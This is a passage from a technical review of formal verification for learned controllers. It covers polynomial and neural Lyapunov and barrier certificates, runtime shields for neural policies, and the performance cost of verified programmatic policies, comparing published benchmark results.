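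The difficulty for polynomials also disappears if the proof can leave out a small ball around the target. On a bounded region without that ball, H falls at some minimum rate, so a polynomial that approximates H and its slopes closely enough falls too. Like the earlier proofs that leave out such a ball, this one doesn't show convergence to the target.

### How high the degree must be

Even when a polynomial certificate exists, the degree it needs can be arbitrarily high. Ahmadi and Parrilo show this with a family of homogeneous cubic systems in two variables. They start from a system whose trajectories are closed curves, along which no nonconstant polynomial stays constant. Turning the velocity inwards by a small angle makes the system stable. If one degree were enough for every angle, then as the angle shrank to zero, the certificates would approach a nonconstant polynomial that stays constant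 along the closed curves. No such polynomial exists, so the required degree grows without limit.

Ahmadi and Parrilo also prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a homogeneous system of degree three is stable. If every stable system of this kind had a certificate of some fixed low degree that sum-of-squares programming could find, stability could be decided efficiently. Unless P = NP, a user therefore can't expect sum-of-squares programming to find a low-degree certificate for every stable system.

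Sum-of-squares programming can also miss a polynomial that is a valid certificate. In one of Ahmadi and Parrilo's examples, the function (x² + y²)/2 falls at the rate M(x − 1, y − 1), where M is the Motzkin polynomial from the second section. Because M isn't a sum of squares, the search can't find this function. It finds no other quadratic certificate either, but it does find one of degree four.

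The search also fails on another example at degrees two, four and six, but for a different reason. The trajectories stretch out in eight directions, and no homogeneous polynomial of degree six or lower follows their shape closely enough. The system is homogeneous and has two variables, and a homogeneous polynomial in two variables is nonnegative exactly when it is a sum of squares. The failed search therefore proves that no certificate of those degrees exists. At degree eight, the search finds one.

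The sum-of-squares test can reject a valid Lyapunov function because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. For homogeneous systems, raising the degree always solves this problem. Ahmadi and Parrilo prove that if a homogeneous polynomial V is a Lyapunov function for such a system, then some power of V passes the test.

A learner that works from sampled states can fail even when the form contains a certificate. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2025), in *Symbolic Reduction for Formal Synthesis of Global Lyapunov Functions*, give this example:

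*dx/dt = −x³ + x⁵y, dy/dt = −y³ − x⁶.*

The only quadratic Lyapunov functions valid everywhere are multiples of x² + y². With 1.001x² + y², the rate of change contains the term 0.002x⁶y, and the function increases at the state (32, 1). The valid coefficients form a line, so the guarantees in the previous section, which need a ball of valid candidates, do not apply. Liu and Fitzsimmons therefore derive exact conditions on the coefficients before the search starts. Here the highest-degree terms of the rate of change have odd degree, so they change sign when x and y both do and have to cancel.

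### The price of a convex search

Requiring a barrier certificate never to increase makes the search convex, but it leaves more safe policies without a certificate. One example is the toy policy that moves the state s to s³, with initial states between −1 and 1 and unsafe states at distance 2 or more from zero.

An earlier section showed that no polynomial proves this policy safe in the non-increasing form. No continuous function does either. From any state above 1, the system eventually passes 2, and the first state beyond 2 is below 8. Suppose B is continuous, and let m be its lowest value between 2 and 8. All these states are unsafe, so m is positive. Since B can't rise along a trajectory, it must be at least m at every state above 1. But B is at most 0 at 1, so it would have to be discontinuous there. The certificate that Murali and colleagues construct for every safe system is discontinuous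 there, since it is 0 on the reachable states and 1 elsewhere.

Imposing the condition only on safe states does not help here, because the argument uses only steps that begin in safe states. Shrinking the initial set to the states between −0.9 and 0.9 does help, because the function min(s², 1) − 0.81 then satisfies the non-increasing form of the condition, although it still isn't a polynomial.

Wooding, Zhang and colleagues note in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) that sum-of-squares methods often impose the condition on all states to simplify the computation. An SMT solver can restrict the check to states where B is low enough to matter, because it is given a fixed candidate and does not need the set of certificates to be convex. The learner then has to find that candidate without a convex search.

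### The effect of the degree in practice

The previous section gave some of the running times Zhu and colleagues measured with certificates of different degrees. They also ran each neural policy with a shield and counted interventions, the times the shield replaced the network's action with the program's. The overhead is the running time the shield adds.

| System | Degree | Verification time | Interventions | Overhead |
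|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | over 2 hours | – | – |
| | 4 | 22.6 s | 40,542 | 7.82% |
| | 8 | 23.6 s | 30,787 | 8.79% |
| Self-driving car | 2 | over 2 hours | – | – |
| | 4 | 24.0 s | 128,851 | 6.97% |
| | 8 | 25.1 s | 123,671 | 26.85% |
| Eight-car platoon | 2 | 172.9 s | 43,952 | 8.36% |
| | 4 | 540.2 s | 37,990 | 9.19% |
| | 8 | over 2 hours | – | – |

A higher-degree polynomial can describe more shapes, so the invariant can be larger and the shield can intervene less often. Going from degree four to eight reduced interventions by 24% on the pendulum but only 4% on the car, where the overhead nearly quadrupled. Zhu and colleagues attribute the higher overhead to evaluating high-degree polynomials at every step. A degree-eight polynomial in the car's four variables can have 495 terms, compared with 70 at degree four.

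A quadratic certificate may exist even though the searches at degree two timed out. A single search at that degree is a small problem, so most of the two hours probably went into repeated attempts with smaller and smaller initial regions.

The intervention counts in the degree experiment are comparable only with each other. Zhu and colleagues also use degree four in their main results, where they report 65 interventions for the pendulum, 236 for the car and 1,080 for the platoon. The counts in the degree experiment are 35 to more than 600 times as high, so the two experiments presumably used different networks or settings.

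### Joining several invariants

A program with branches can combine simple certificates into a more complicated invariant. For example, the oscillator program's invariant is the region where the smaller of the polynomials E₁ and E₂ is at most 0. The minimum of two polynomials is usually not a polynomial.

The verifier has to prove each branch separately, but no single proof gets larger. It also has to check that the regions together contain every initial state, which takes a query involving all the certificates. Each region must still be invariant under its own branch, so the method can't use a region that trajectories leave briefly before they return.

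### Letting the barrier rise temporarily

k-inductive barrier certificates allow such brief departures. Wooding and colleagues use these conditions, where k is a number of steps and ε is a permitted rise:

1. B ≤ 0 at every initial state.
2. B > (k − 1)ε at every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B ≤ (k − 1)ε, one step raises B by at most ε.
4. Wherever B ≤ 0, B is no higher after k steps than before.

With k = 1, B must be at most 0 after every step. With k = 2, B may rise to ε after one step but must be back at 0 or below after the next, and the third condition only has to hold where B ≤ 0.

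Suppose that a policy moves the point (x, y) to (2y, 0.2x), that the system starts within distance 1 of the origin, and that states beyond distance 2 are unsafe. The function B = x² + y² − 1 is not an ordinary barrier certificate, because the point (0, 1) moves to (2, 0), where B is 3. But two steps multiply both variables by 0.4, so the point returns to the starting region. With k = 2 and ε = 3, B meets all four conditions. (An ordinary certificate also exists here, x² + 4y² − 4, but in a larger problem a suitable shape may be harder to find.)

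Verification becomes harder because the verifier has to handle k steps at once. The next state of the Duffing oscillator is a polynomial of degree three in the current state, so the state after two steps has degree nine and the state after three steps has degree 27. With a certificate B of degree four, the condition on B has degree 12 for one step, 36 for two, and 108 for three. The sum-of-squares matrix would have 1,540 rows for three steps, compared with 28 for one.

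The conditions on a Lyapunov function can be weakened too. For the system dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −x³ − y³, the function V = x⁴ + 2y² changes at the rate −4y⁴. This is zero wherever y = 0, so V doesn't meet the usual condition of falling everywhere except at the target. But if y = 0 and x ≠ 0, y immediately starts to change and V falls again. By LaSalle's theorem, this is enough to prove convergence.

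In their 2025 paper, Liu and Fitzsimmons turn this reasoning into a solver query. They take successive time derivatives of V until at least one is nonzero at every state except the target. This example requires derivatives up to the fifth, which equals −96x¹² where y = 0. The verifier can work with a simpler V, but the later derivatives are polynomials of higher degree.

### Formulas beyond polynomials

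A logarithm or a ratio can sometimes replace a polynomial with little extra work for the verifier. The rate of ln(1 + x²) + y² in the first example contains no logarithm, and its numerator is a sum of squares. For the ratio R, the sign of the rate depends only on the polynomial x⁶ + 7x⁴y² − 3x²y⁴ + y⁶, which is positive except at the origin. A polynomial verifier can therefore check that both functions fall. The difficulty is knowing which formula to try, such as one with the fifth power that appears in R.

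If the sines or exponentials do not cancel, the verifier has to handle them directly. The SMT solvers that Cao and colleagues tested often failed at this, so the proof had to be done in Lean, which is much slower.

### Piecewise and neural certificates

A certificate can also vary with the policy's branches. Chen and colleagues use a quadratic function of the current state and the next few states. If the closed-loop system determines the next state by a different linear rule in each region, the certificate is a different quadratic function of the current state in each region. With two state variables, it has 10 coefficients if it includes one future state and 21 if it includes two, regardless of the number of regions.

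The verifier still has to consider every region. Its optimization problem has a yes/no variable for each region at each step, to record which rule applies. Checking a certificate that uses two future states takes three steps, because the condition compares the certificate's value now with its value one step later. For the system with 211 branches in the previous section, this means 633 yes/no variables and more than nine million sequences of branches, although many of them may be impossible.

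Neural certificates can approximate a much wider range of shapes. If every neuron computes max(0, z) for a linear expression z, the network is piecewise linear, and the verifier can describe it with one yes/no variable per neuron. A certificate with 100 such neurons needs up to 200 variables, because the verifier must evaluate it at both the current state and the next one.

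## How much performance is given up for the proof?

A safe controller can still be slow or wasteful. A search that accepts only policies with a certificate also rejects some safe policies, possibly including the best. The program it returns may therefore perform worse than a neural network trained only for reward.

### Where the loss comes from

The gap between the best safe policy and the program that a search returns has three possible causes:

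1. The program class doesn't contain the best safe policy.
2. The certificate rejects the best programs in the class.
3. The search misses the best program that it could have proved.

(The best policy of all may be unsafe. Giving that one up is the price of safety, not of the proof.)

The one-dimensional example shows how much performance a search can lose. An action u between −1 and 1 moves the state x to 1.2x + u, and the loop in the second section accepted u = −0.25x because it was the first candidate with a proof. From x = 3, this program takes 67 steps to bring x within 0.1 of zero. The program u = −1.2x, clipped to the same limits, takes five, the fewest possible, and the same certificate, x² − 9, proves it safe. Since the program class and the certificate both allow the faster program, the whole loss comes from stopping at the first proof.

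Requiring a certificate can also reduce performance. In the toy system from the first section, one policy cubes the state and another halves it. Starting from 0.5, cubing brings the state below 0.001 in three steps, while halving takes nine. Both policies are safe, but only the halving policy has a polynomial certificate in the non-increasing form.

In the imitation method of Zhu and colleagues, the penalty for unsafe states can also reduce performance. A linear policy uses the same constants everywhere in its region, so when the search changes them to avoid an unsafe state, the program's actions also move away from the oracle's in states where the oracle was right.

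### Programs against shielded networks

Zhu and colleagues measured the total performance loss on their 15 benchmark systems. Over 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps, they counted how many steps each system took on average to reach a steady state under the verified program and under the shielded neural network.

| System | Failures without shield | Steps, shielded network | Steps, program | Ratio | Interventions | Overhead |
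|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC motor | 0 | 11.9 | 12.2 | 1.03 | 0 | 2.0% |
| Blood glucose | 0 | 2,464 | 2,599 | 1.05 | 0 | 5.2% |
| Magnetic pointer | 0 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 1.06 | 0 | 2.9% |
| Tape drive | 0 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 1.20 | 0 | 2.6% |
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 7.6 | 9.6 | 1.26 | 8 | 3.2% |
| Suspension | 0 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 1.30 | 0 | 8.7% |
| Pendulum | 60 | 44.2 | 58.6 | 1.33 | 65 | 9.7% |
| Quadcopter | 182 | 7.2 | 9.8 | 1.36 | 185 | 6.4% |
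| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 38.5 | 55.4 | 1.44 | 1,080 | 6.1% |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 693.5 | 1,135.3 | 1.64 | 93,703 | 21.3% |
| Satellite | 0 | 5.7 | 9.7 | 1.70 | 0 | 3.4% |
| Lane keeping | 36 | 375.3 | 643.5 | 1.71 | 64 | 8.7% |
| Data-center cooling | 0 | 14.6 | 40.1 | 2.75 | 0 | 4.7% |
| CartPole | 47 | 681.3 | 1,912.6 | 2.81 | 1,799 | 5.6% |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 145.9 | 513.6 | 3.52 | 236 | 4.7% |

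Failures are the runs, out of 1,000, in which the network alone reached an unsafe state. Interventions are totals over all the runs. The oscillator has 18 state variables and is not the Duffing oscillator from the earlier sections.

The program was slower on every system, by 36% in the median case. On the DC motor the difference was only 3%, while the self-driving car took 5.1 simulated seconds to settle under the program and 1.5 under the shielded network. (The paper's text lists the oscillator among the systems where the program was slower by a factor of two or more, but the measured ratio is 1.64.)

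These ratios combine all three causes. Separating them would require knowing how fast the best linear program is without a proof, which Zhu and colleagues don't report. In their experiment with certificates of different degrees, they counted interventions, not the program's steps. They also give no settling times for the network without its shield, so the results don't show whether the shield slows the network down.

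### How the shield works

The shield is the authors' answer to the loss. It leaves the network in charge and keeps the program as a backup. At every step it applies three lines:

```
s′ ← predicted next state under the network's action
if s′ is inside the invariant:   use the network's action
else:                            use the program's action
```

The system starts inside the invariant and is safe as long as it stays there. If the network's action is predicted to keep it inside, that action is used. Otherwise, the program's action is used, which the proof shows will keep it inside. This holds for any network, but the prediction relies on the model, so the guarantee has the same limits as the program's own proof.

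Suppose the program in the one-dimensional example is u = −0.25x, with the invariant |x| ≤ 3, and the network pushes the state outwards with u = 0.5. At x = 2, the network's action leads to x = 2.9, so the shield allows it. At x = 2.8, the same action would lead to x = 3.86, outside the invariant, so the shield substitutes the program's action, u = −0.7, and the next state is x = 2.66.

The shield also blocks some harmless actions. At x = 2.8, doing nothing leads to 3.36, which is outside the invariant. But the unsafe set begins at 4, and full braking from 3.36 brings the state back to 3.03 and then 2.64. The shield blocks doing nothing here only because the certificate doesn't cover the states between 3 and 4.

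In the simulations, the shield prevented every failure, usually with few interventions. On the pendulum, it replaced 65 of five million actions. With the wider limit of 90 degrees, the network never triggered the shield, although the invariant was much smaller than the permitted region.

The eight-car platoon needed 1,080 interventions, 27 for every run that had failed without the shield. Zhu and colleagues explain that after a correction the network often chose another unsafe action at the next step, so the program had to act several times before the cars reached states the network could handle. They found that every intervention on this system occurred in a state that was truly unsafe for the network.

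On the oscillator, the shield replaced almost 2% of actions, and 74% of these interventions prevented an unsafe action. Zhu and colleagues attribute the other 26% to the penalty in the imitation score. They explain that the network made so many unsafe decisions that the search weighted safety above closeness to the network. This is plausible, but they did not test it by repeating the search with a smaller penalty. An invariant that is too small also causes needless interventions, as in the one-dimensional example, so the 26% may have both causes.

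The overhead stayed below 10% on every system except the oscillator, where the many interventions raised it to 21%.

Shields are still in use. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes a runtime monitor that overrules a car's neural controller in the same way, and a pipeline that generates the monitor's code and proves its arithmetic correct. It also describes how a verifier can search the invariant before deployment for a state in which the network's action would violate the monitor. If there is none, the monitor would never intervene, and the network keeps its full performance.

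### Moving to a new environment

Zhu and colleagues also tested how well a new shield protects an old network, as in the Segway example from the third section. When they tightened the pendulum's angle limit from 90 to 30 degrees and its angular velocity limit from 90 to 30 degrees per second, the old network on its own failed in 41 of 1,000 runs. The new shield prevented all 41 failures with 414 interventions, or about one in 12,000 actions.

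They repeated this with larger networks, of 1,200 and 900 neurons in two hidden layers, which had taken at least 1,500 seconds each to train:

| Change | Failures without shield | Time to find the shield | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, pole 0.15 m longer | 3 | 239 s | 8 |
| Pendulum, 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 581 s | 8,748 |
| Pendulum, 0.15 m longer | 76 | 483 s | 7,060 |
| Self-driving car, new obstacle | 203 | 392 s | 108,320 |

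A single linear policy was enough in each case, and finding it took much less time than training a network. Adding the obstacle led to far more interventions than the other changes did, about 108 per run, presumably because the network had never had to avoid anything there. The shield kept the car from hitting the obstacle, but Zhu and colleagues don't report settling times for these four cases, so the loss in performance is unknown.

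### Training with the shield switched on

A network trained without a shield has no training data on the corrections the shield will later make to its actions. *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2021) therefore runs the shield during training as well. The training data record the action the system actually took, whether it came from the network or the shield.

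The linear-quadratic regulator, a standard design method, computes several linear policies from the system's equations rather than by imitating a network. A schedule switches between these policies every 100 steps, and reachability analysis proves the schedule safe for 500 or 1,000 steps under bounded noise. The proof allows for more noise than the system has, and this margin lets the network depart somewhat from the verified action.

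The method works only on linear systems, or on linear approximations whose error fits within the noise bounds. Some of the test systems consist of two, four or eight slightly different copies of a smaller system.

The reward is for keeping the system moving, for example keeping a pendulum's angular velocity above a threshold. The verified policies tend to bring the system to rest, so they score badly on their own. On the 23 systems with published rewards, the shielded network received between 1.2 and 31 times as much reward as the verified policies alone.

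The shielded network also earned more reward than an unshielded one trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on 19 of the 23 systems. The ratio of the two rewards ranged from 0.60 to 3.61, and the four exceptions were systems made of two or four copies of CartPole or a car platoon. During training, the unshielded networks violated the safety limits between 3 and 3.6 million times per system, and the shielded ones never did. So safety didn't have to lower the reward, possibly because the shield lets training focus on the rest of the task.

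Two further experiments come closer to measuring how much performance is lost to the proof. In one, Xiong and Jagannathan increased the noise until they could prove safety only with some probability, such as 97% for the pendulum. The shielded network's advantage over PPO then grew from 2.65 to 3.14 on the pendulum, with 13 violations during training, and from 3.35 to 4.12 on a drone flying in wind, with 1,076. The weaker guarantee may have left the network more freedom. But the added noise also affected the PPO network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the guarantee.

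The other experiment varied only the oracle's goal. Xiong and Jagannathan trained one network just to keep a pendulum safe and another to keep it both safe and moving. They extracted 50 linear policies from each network and ran the 2019 verifier on them. The verifier proved 35 of the policies from the first network safe and none from the second. Since the program class and verifier were the same, the difference came from what the programs had to imitate. The experiment doesn't show whether the rejected policies were unsafe or only lacked a certificate of the required form.

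### Programs trained directly for reward

If imitation causes much of the loss, programs trained directly on the reward should do better. Qiu and Zhu tested this on eight standard simulated tasks, most of which involve making a robot walk, run or swim. Higher rewards are better, so −144 is better than −146.

| Task | Neural network | Program trained directly | Program imitating the network | Decision tree imitating the network |
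|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −5.01 | −5.05 | −5.79 | −4.79 |
| Walker2d | 4,752 | 5,178 | 3,672 | 1,714 |
| Hopper | 3,634 | 3,535 | 1,646 | 2,995 |
| HalfCheetah | 14,627 | 10,773 | 3,569 | 2,810 |
| Ant | 5,786 | 5,680 | 4,875 | 3,504 |
| Swimmer | 335 | 340 | 335 | 334 |
| BipedalWalker | 287 | 274 | 273 | 252 |
| Pendulum | −146 | −144 | −146 | −149 |

Qiu and Zhu call their programs comparable to the networks, and on seven of the tasks the program comes within 5% of the network or beats it. But on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the program's reward is 26% lower.

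The imitating and directly trained programs use the same language, so comparing them helps separate the effect of the search from that of the program class. On HalfCheetah, the imitating program scored 11,058 points less than the network it imitated. Direct training recovered 7,204 of those points, so at least 65% of the loss came from the search. The remaining 3,854 points may come from the language or from the search. These figures are averages of only three runs, and on four of the tasks, including HalfCheetah, the networks and programs were trained with different algorithms.

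Qiu and Zhu also isolated the effect of the program class by running the same search in two languages on four harder tasks. Programs in the first language choose between linear rules, while those in the second combine pretrained neural networks for skills such as moving left or jumping. The linear programs finished with 36% to 95% of the initial distance to the goal remaining, compared with 3% to 14% for the programs with skills. The linear language was clearly too weak for these tasks, but a proof about the better programs would have to cover the neural networks inside them.

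Programs can also outperform networks in unfamiliar conditions. When a quadcopter had to fly an obstacle course twice as long as in training, it reached the goal safely in 85.6% of runs under the program and 69.6% under a network trained with the same algorithm. When a car had to leave a parking spot under changed conditions, the program succeeded in all 500 runs and the network in 82.6%.

All these figures come from simulation and don't show how much reward a program would lose if it also needed a proof. Earlier sections contain some evidence on this. Seven of the 14 programs that Wang and Zhu took from this algorithm passed verification unchanged, so they lost no performance to the proof. The repairs by Kresse and colleagues raised the average reward on their cruise-control task. But the steel-rolling policy that got stuck had passed all three of its safety proofs, so performance still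 has to be tested separately.

Loops can give programs a further advantage. *Reward-Guided Synthesis of Intelligent Agents with Control Structures* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies long robot tasks where the reward arrives only at the end or after a few critical steps. A neural policy has to find a successful sequence of actions by trial and error, and the number of attempts grows exponentially with the sequence's length. A program that can cross one room can repeat the same instructions in a loop to cross the next. Cui and colleagues report that their programs outperformed deep reinforcement learning by large margins. The user has to supply the basic skills and conditions, such as "the way ahead is clear". The search uses only rewards, without counterexamples from a specification.

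### When a program can be optimal

For some tasks, restricting the policy to a program provably loses no performance. In *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2024) consider a point that moves across a square divided into polygonal regions. Each region allows only certain directions, such as up and right. The task is to reach a target region in as few straight moves as possible.

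A program that chooses one action per region cannot always follow the shortest path. In one example, the shortest path crosses the same triangle twice, going right the first time and left the second. The language of Shabadi and colleagues handles this with loops of the form "follow these instructions until you reach this edge". The program can give different instructions on the second crossing because the current loop indicates how far along the path it is.

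Shabadi and colleagues prove that whenever the target is reachable, some program in their language is optimal, and that its size grows at most with the fourth power of the number of regions. Doubling the number of regions multiplies this bound by 16, so the bound allows very long programs. They leave open whether much shorter programs could come close to the optimum, and how to verify programs in their language. The setting is also special, because in three dimensions no algorithm can decide in every case whether the target is reachable.

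### Recent comparisons

Language models are now used to search for programs directly. In *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025), programs evolved with a language model's help performed about as well as PPO networks on two standard tasks, landing a spacecraft and racing a car, and needed much less computation to run. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) cites work by Weng in which a coding agent revised rule-based controllers using rewards, logs, tests and replays, and reached scores competitive with PPO.

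These score comparisons are evidence about the program class and the search, but they don't measure how much performance is lost by requiring a certificate. The evidence on scores is also incomplete. *EliteTable* (2026), which describes a system that improves policies by editing their source code, warns that matched comparisons with neural training are still missing. Its ten searches per task show how much the results vary, but not whether they would hold with other language models or prompts.

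Another way to keep performance is to accept a weaker guarantee for a neural policy. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) trains networks to keep a vehicle in its lane, and the networks generally earn rewards on par with ordinary reinforcement learning. A verifier checks each network from 2,000 random initial states. The share that passes gives a lower bound on the probability that the vehicle stays in its lane from a random start. The bound covers a limited number of steps, whereas the 2019 certificates cover every initial state for unlimited time.

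## Is a program still easier to verify than a neural network?

Much of the performance loss in the previous section comes from replacing a neural network with a program. The replacement would be unnecessary if a verifier could prove the network itself safe. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues judged that the best network verifiers could not prove safety over an unlimited time horizon for systems with complex dynamics.

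Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, explain why a neural policy is harder to verify over many time steps. The obvious method copies the network once for every step. Their spacecraft takes about 50 steps to dock, so a proof about one docking would need about 50 copies of the policy. No finite number of copies covers unlimited time. A certificate avoids this because its conditions involve only one state and the next, so the verifier needs one copy of the policy and the certificate evaluated at both states.

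### Programs and networks on the same benchmarks

In a 2023 paper, Wang and Zhu compared programs and neural networks directly. They used VEL to verify a program for each of their 14 benchmarks. For the same benchmarks, they trained neural policies with two or three hidden layers of 16 to 100 neurons and tried to verify these with ReachNN\* and Verisig.

The final check took less than 10 seconds for 12 of the 14 programs. On ten benchmarks, at least one of the two tools proved the network correct. The faster tool took between 12 and 83 seconds on eight of these, and about 12 and 25 minutes on the other two. Neither tool produced a proof on the remaining four.

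These totals favor the programs partly because VEL had adjusted seven of them until its own verifier could prove them, while nobody adjusted the networks to suit ReachNN\* or Verisig. The other seven programs passed at the first attempt, so they allow a fairer comparison. Times are in seconds:

| Benchmark | Program | Network, ReachNN\* | Network, Verisig |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2 (two variables) | 0.25 | 32 | unknown |
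| B3 (two variables) | 1.96 | 130 | 47 |
| B4 (three variables) | 0.63 | 20 | 12 |
| Pendulum | 0.95 | 57 | unknown |
| CartPole | 8.97 | unknown | unknown |
| Cart on a spring | 3.71 | unknown | 83 |
| MountainCar | 233.45 | not applicable | 52 |

The program was faster to verify on every benchmark except MountainCar, a hybrid system for which Wang and Zhu had not optimized VEL. They present the times to show that verifying a program is fast enough to repeat within a training loop, not to compare the tools. On the cart with a spring, ReachNN\* ran for more than 13,000 seconds and returned sets too loose to use. At that speed, a hundred checks would take about two weeks.

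Part of the gap comes from size. VEL verifies a smooth version of the program, which contains the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) once for each condition. Each neuron in these networks applies the same function, so a network with two layers of 20 neurons contains it 40 times.

### Training a network and its certificate together

The tool *Fossil 2.0* trains a neural policy and a neural certificate together. One part of the training penalizes the certificate at sampled states where it violates a condition. Another part, which doesn't depend on the certificate, rewards the policy for moving the state back towards the target. An SMT solver then checks the certificate in the usual counterexample loop.

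The user chooses the function that each neuron applies. If a certificate is a network with one hidden layer and every neuron squares its input, it is a quadratic polynomial, which Z3 can check exactly. Other functions let the certificate take more shapes but make it harder for the solver to check.

In December 2025, Abate, one of Fossil's developers, still saw an "acute need for scalable solutions". Cao and colleagues gave Fossil 40 minutes for each of 49 systems, and it reported a certificate for eight. Their tool, LLM2Cert, proved 38. The two tools also search differently, so the gap can't be attributed to verification alone.

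Mandal and colleagues used Marabou, a verifier built for neural networks, instead of a general SMT solver. Their spacecraft has four state variables, two for position and two for velocity, and must slow down as it approaches the docking position. When Marabou finds a counterexample, their loop adds several nearby states to the samples.

With ordinary certificates, only one of 25 attempts succeeded within 12 hours when starting positions were up to 1 meter from the target in each direction. Mandal and colleagues then fixed the certificate's value on the goal and the unsafe set in advance, which left fewer conditions to learn. This extended the range to 3 meters. To extend it further, they trained a sequence of policies. The first reaches the goal from nearby, and each later one only has to reach the region that the previous certificate covers. Five stages covered starts up to 11 meters away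 in each direction and took about 5.7 hours in total.

The result resembles the branching programs of Zhu and colleagues. Each policy has two layers of 20 neurons, or about 560 constants, compared with more than 48,000 in the networks those programs replaced. In simulation, a policy with two layers of 64 neurons docked safely every time, but Mandal and colleagues chose the smallest networks for which the loop would finish in a reasonable time.

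*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) applied both certificates and reachability analysis to the docking problem. Certificates did better than reachability analysis, which gave no formal guarantee.

### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation is faster than exact reasoning but less precise. It goes through the network layer by layer and bounds each neuron's output above and below by linear functions of the input.

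Take the one-dimensional example again, where an action u moves the state x to 1.2x + u, and suppose the policy is a network with two neurons:

*u = −0.25 · max(0, x) + 0.25 · max(0, −x).*

This equals −0.25x, but the verifier doesn't use that simplification. It has to prove that the system stays between −3 and 3. On that interval, max(0, x) lies between 0 and 0.5x + 1.5, the straight line through its endpoints, and max(0, −x) lies between 0 and 1.5 − 0.5x. The action is therefore at most 0.375 − 0.125x, and the next state is at most 1.075x + 0.375. At x = 3 this bound is 3.6, so the check is inconclusive.

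The verifier then splits the interval at 0. For x between 0 and 3, the neurons return exactly x and 0, so the next state is 0.95x, which is at most 2.85. The other half is symmetric, so the proof is complete. The interval calculation in the second section needed ten pieces for the same policy because it did not account for how the two terms depend on x.

In continuous time, the verifier also has to bound the certificate's slopes, which are products of slopes from different layers. If a is at least a₁ and b is at least b₁, then (a − a₁)(b − b₁) is at least 0. Multiplying this out gives

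*ab ≥ a₁b + ab₁ − a₁b₁,*

so a linear expression bounds the product from below. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, combine such bounds with linear bounds on the dynamics. They divide the state space into triangles, or the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions, and split any piece where the bounds are inconclusive. A graphics processor checks many pieces at once.

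On two benchmarks, Vertovec and colleagues' method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds to verify networks that took dReal 635 and 1,820 seconds. On two others, their method took 25 and 145 seconds, and dReal timed out. The largest network had hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons. But these checks do not include a neural policy. For systems with a free action, they prove that at every state, some allowed action keeps the system safe, not that a particular policy chooses it.

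### Verifying the whole neural closed loop

In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) train the policy together with a neural Lyapunov function V and verify both with alpha-beta-CROWN, which uses linear bound propagation.

The training relies on Zubov's theorem, which describes the entire region of attraction by a function that is 0 at the target and approaches 1 at the region's edge. The first stage trains V to resemble this function, using states from inside and outside the current estimate of the region. It also enlarges the training area to include converging trajectories. The second stage uses a counterexample loop to remove the remaining violations.

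Neither stage was enough alone on the cart-pole task. Without the first stage, the counterexample loop never produced a policy that passed even the simulation tests. The first stage alone always produced a policy that passed those tests, but never one that passed the formal check. Li and colleagues explain that counterexamples accumulate faster than training can eliminate them when the starting point is poor.

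The verification times show how quickly the cost grows:

| System | State variables | dReal | alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 10.9 hours | 3.9 s |
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 28 minutes | 3.9 s |
| Path tracking, small limit | 2 | 2.4 minutes | 3.7 s |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | no answer | 21 hours |
| Planar quadrotor, one region only | 6 | – | 58 hours |

On systems with two variables, the new verifier was between about 30 and 10,000 times as fast as dReal. For the cart, it proved a region of attraction more than 300 times as large as the best earlier method had. For the planar quadrotor, it proved only that trajectories stay within a certain region, not that they approach the target. For a quadrotor moving in three dimensions, which has 12 state variables, the evidence is a million simulated runs, and longer searches often still found counterexamples.

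Training on the verifier's bounds can make networks easier to verify, much as VEL does for programs. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi and Li, 2024) splits the difficult parts of the state space during training and reuses the pieces in the final check. At least for small systems, this weakens the argument that only programs take little enough compute to verify inside a training loop.

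The number of state variables still limits verification in results from 2026. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses bound-based training to handle systems with random disturbances and up to five state variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) verifies six systems on graphics processors, but notes that the computation required still grows rapidly with the number of variables.

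One exception is *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026), which certifies an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables. Its method requires a monotone system, in which raising one variable never lowers any variable at the next step. If the certificate B is also monotone, then among all the states in a box, the upper corner leads to the highest value of B at the next step, so simulating one step from that corner can be enough to check the whole box. The unsafe set must also fit this order, as it does in a traffic network where longer queues are never safer than shorter ones.

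Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. The embedding may be loose, however. The interval calculation in the second section used one such embedding, which tracks only an upper and a lower bound. Without splitting, the calculation failed to prove that a safe policy was safe.

### What a program still offers

In 2019, Zhu and colleagues verified programmatic policies for systems with up to 18 state variables. The general methods above have not verified a neural policy on a system that large, though the neural experiments used different dynamics, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

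A short program adds little to the verification conditions. The pendulum policy adds two constants, and standard sum-of-squares software or Z3 can handle the resulting polynomials. For neural networks, Li and colleagues had to extend their verifier with new bounds on the derivatives of common activation functions. An engineer can also read a short program directly, though its certificate is usually harder to interpret.

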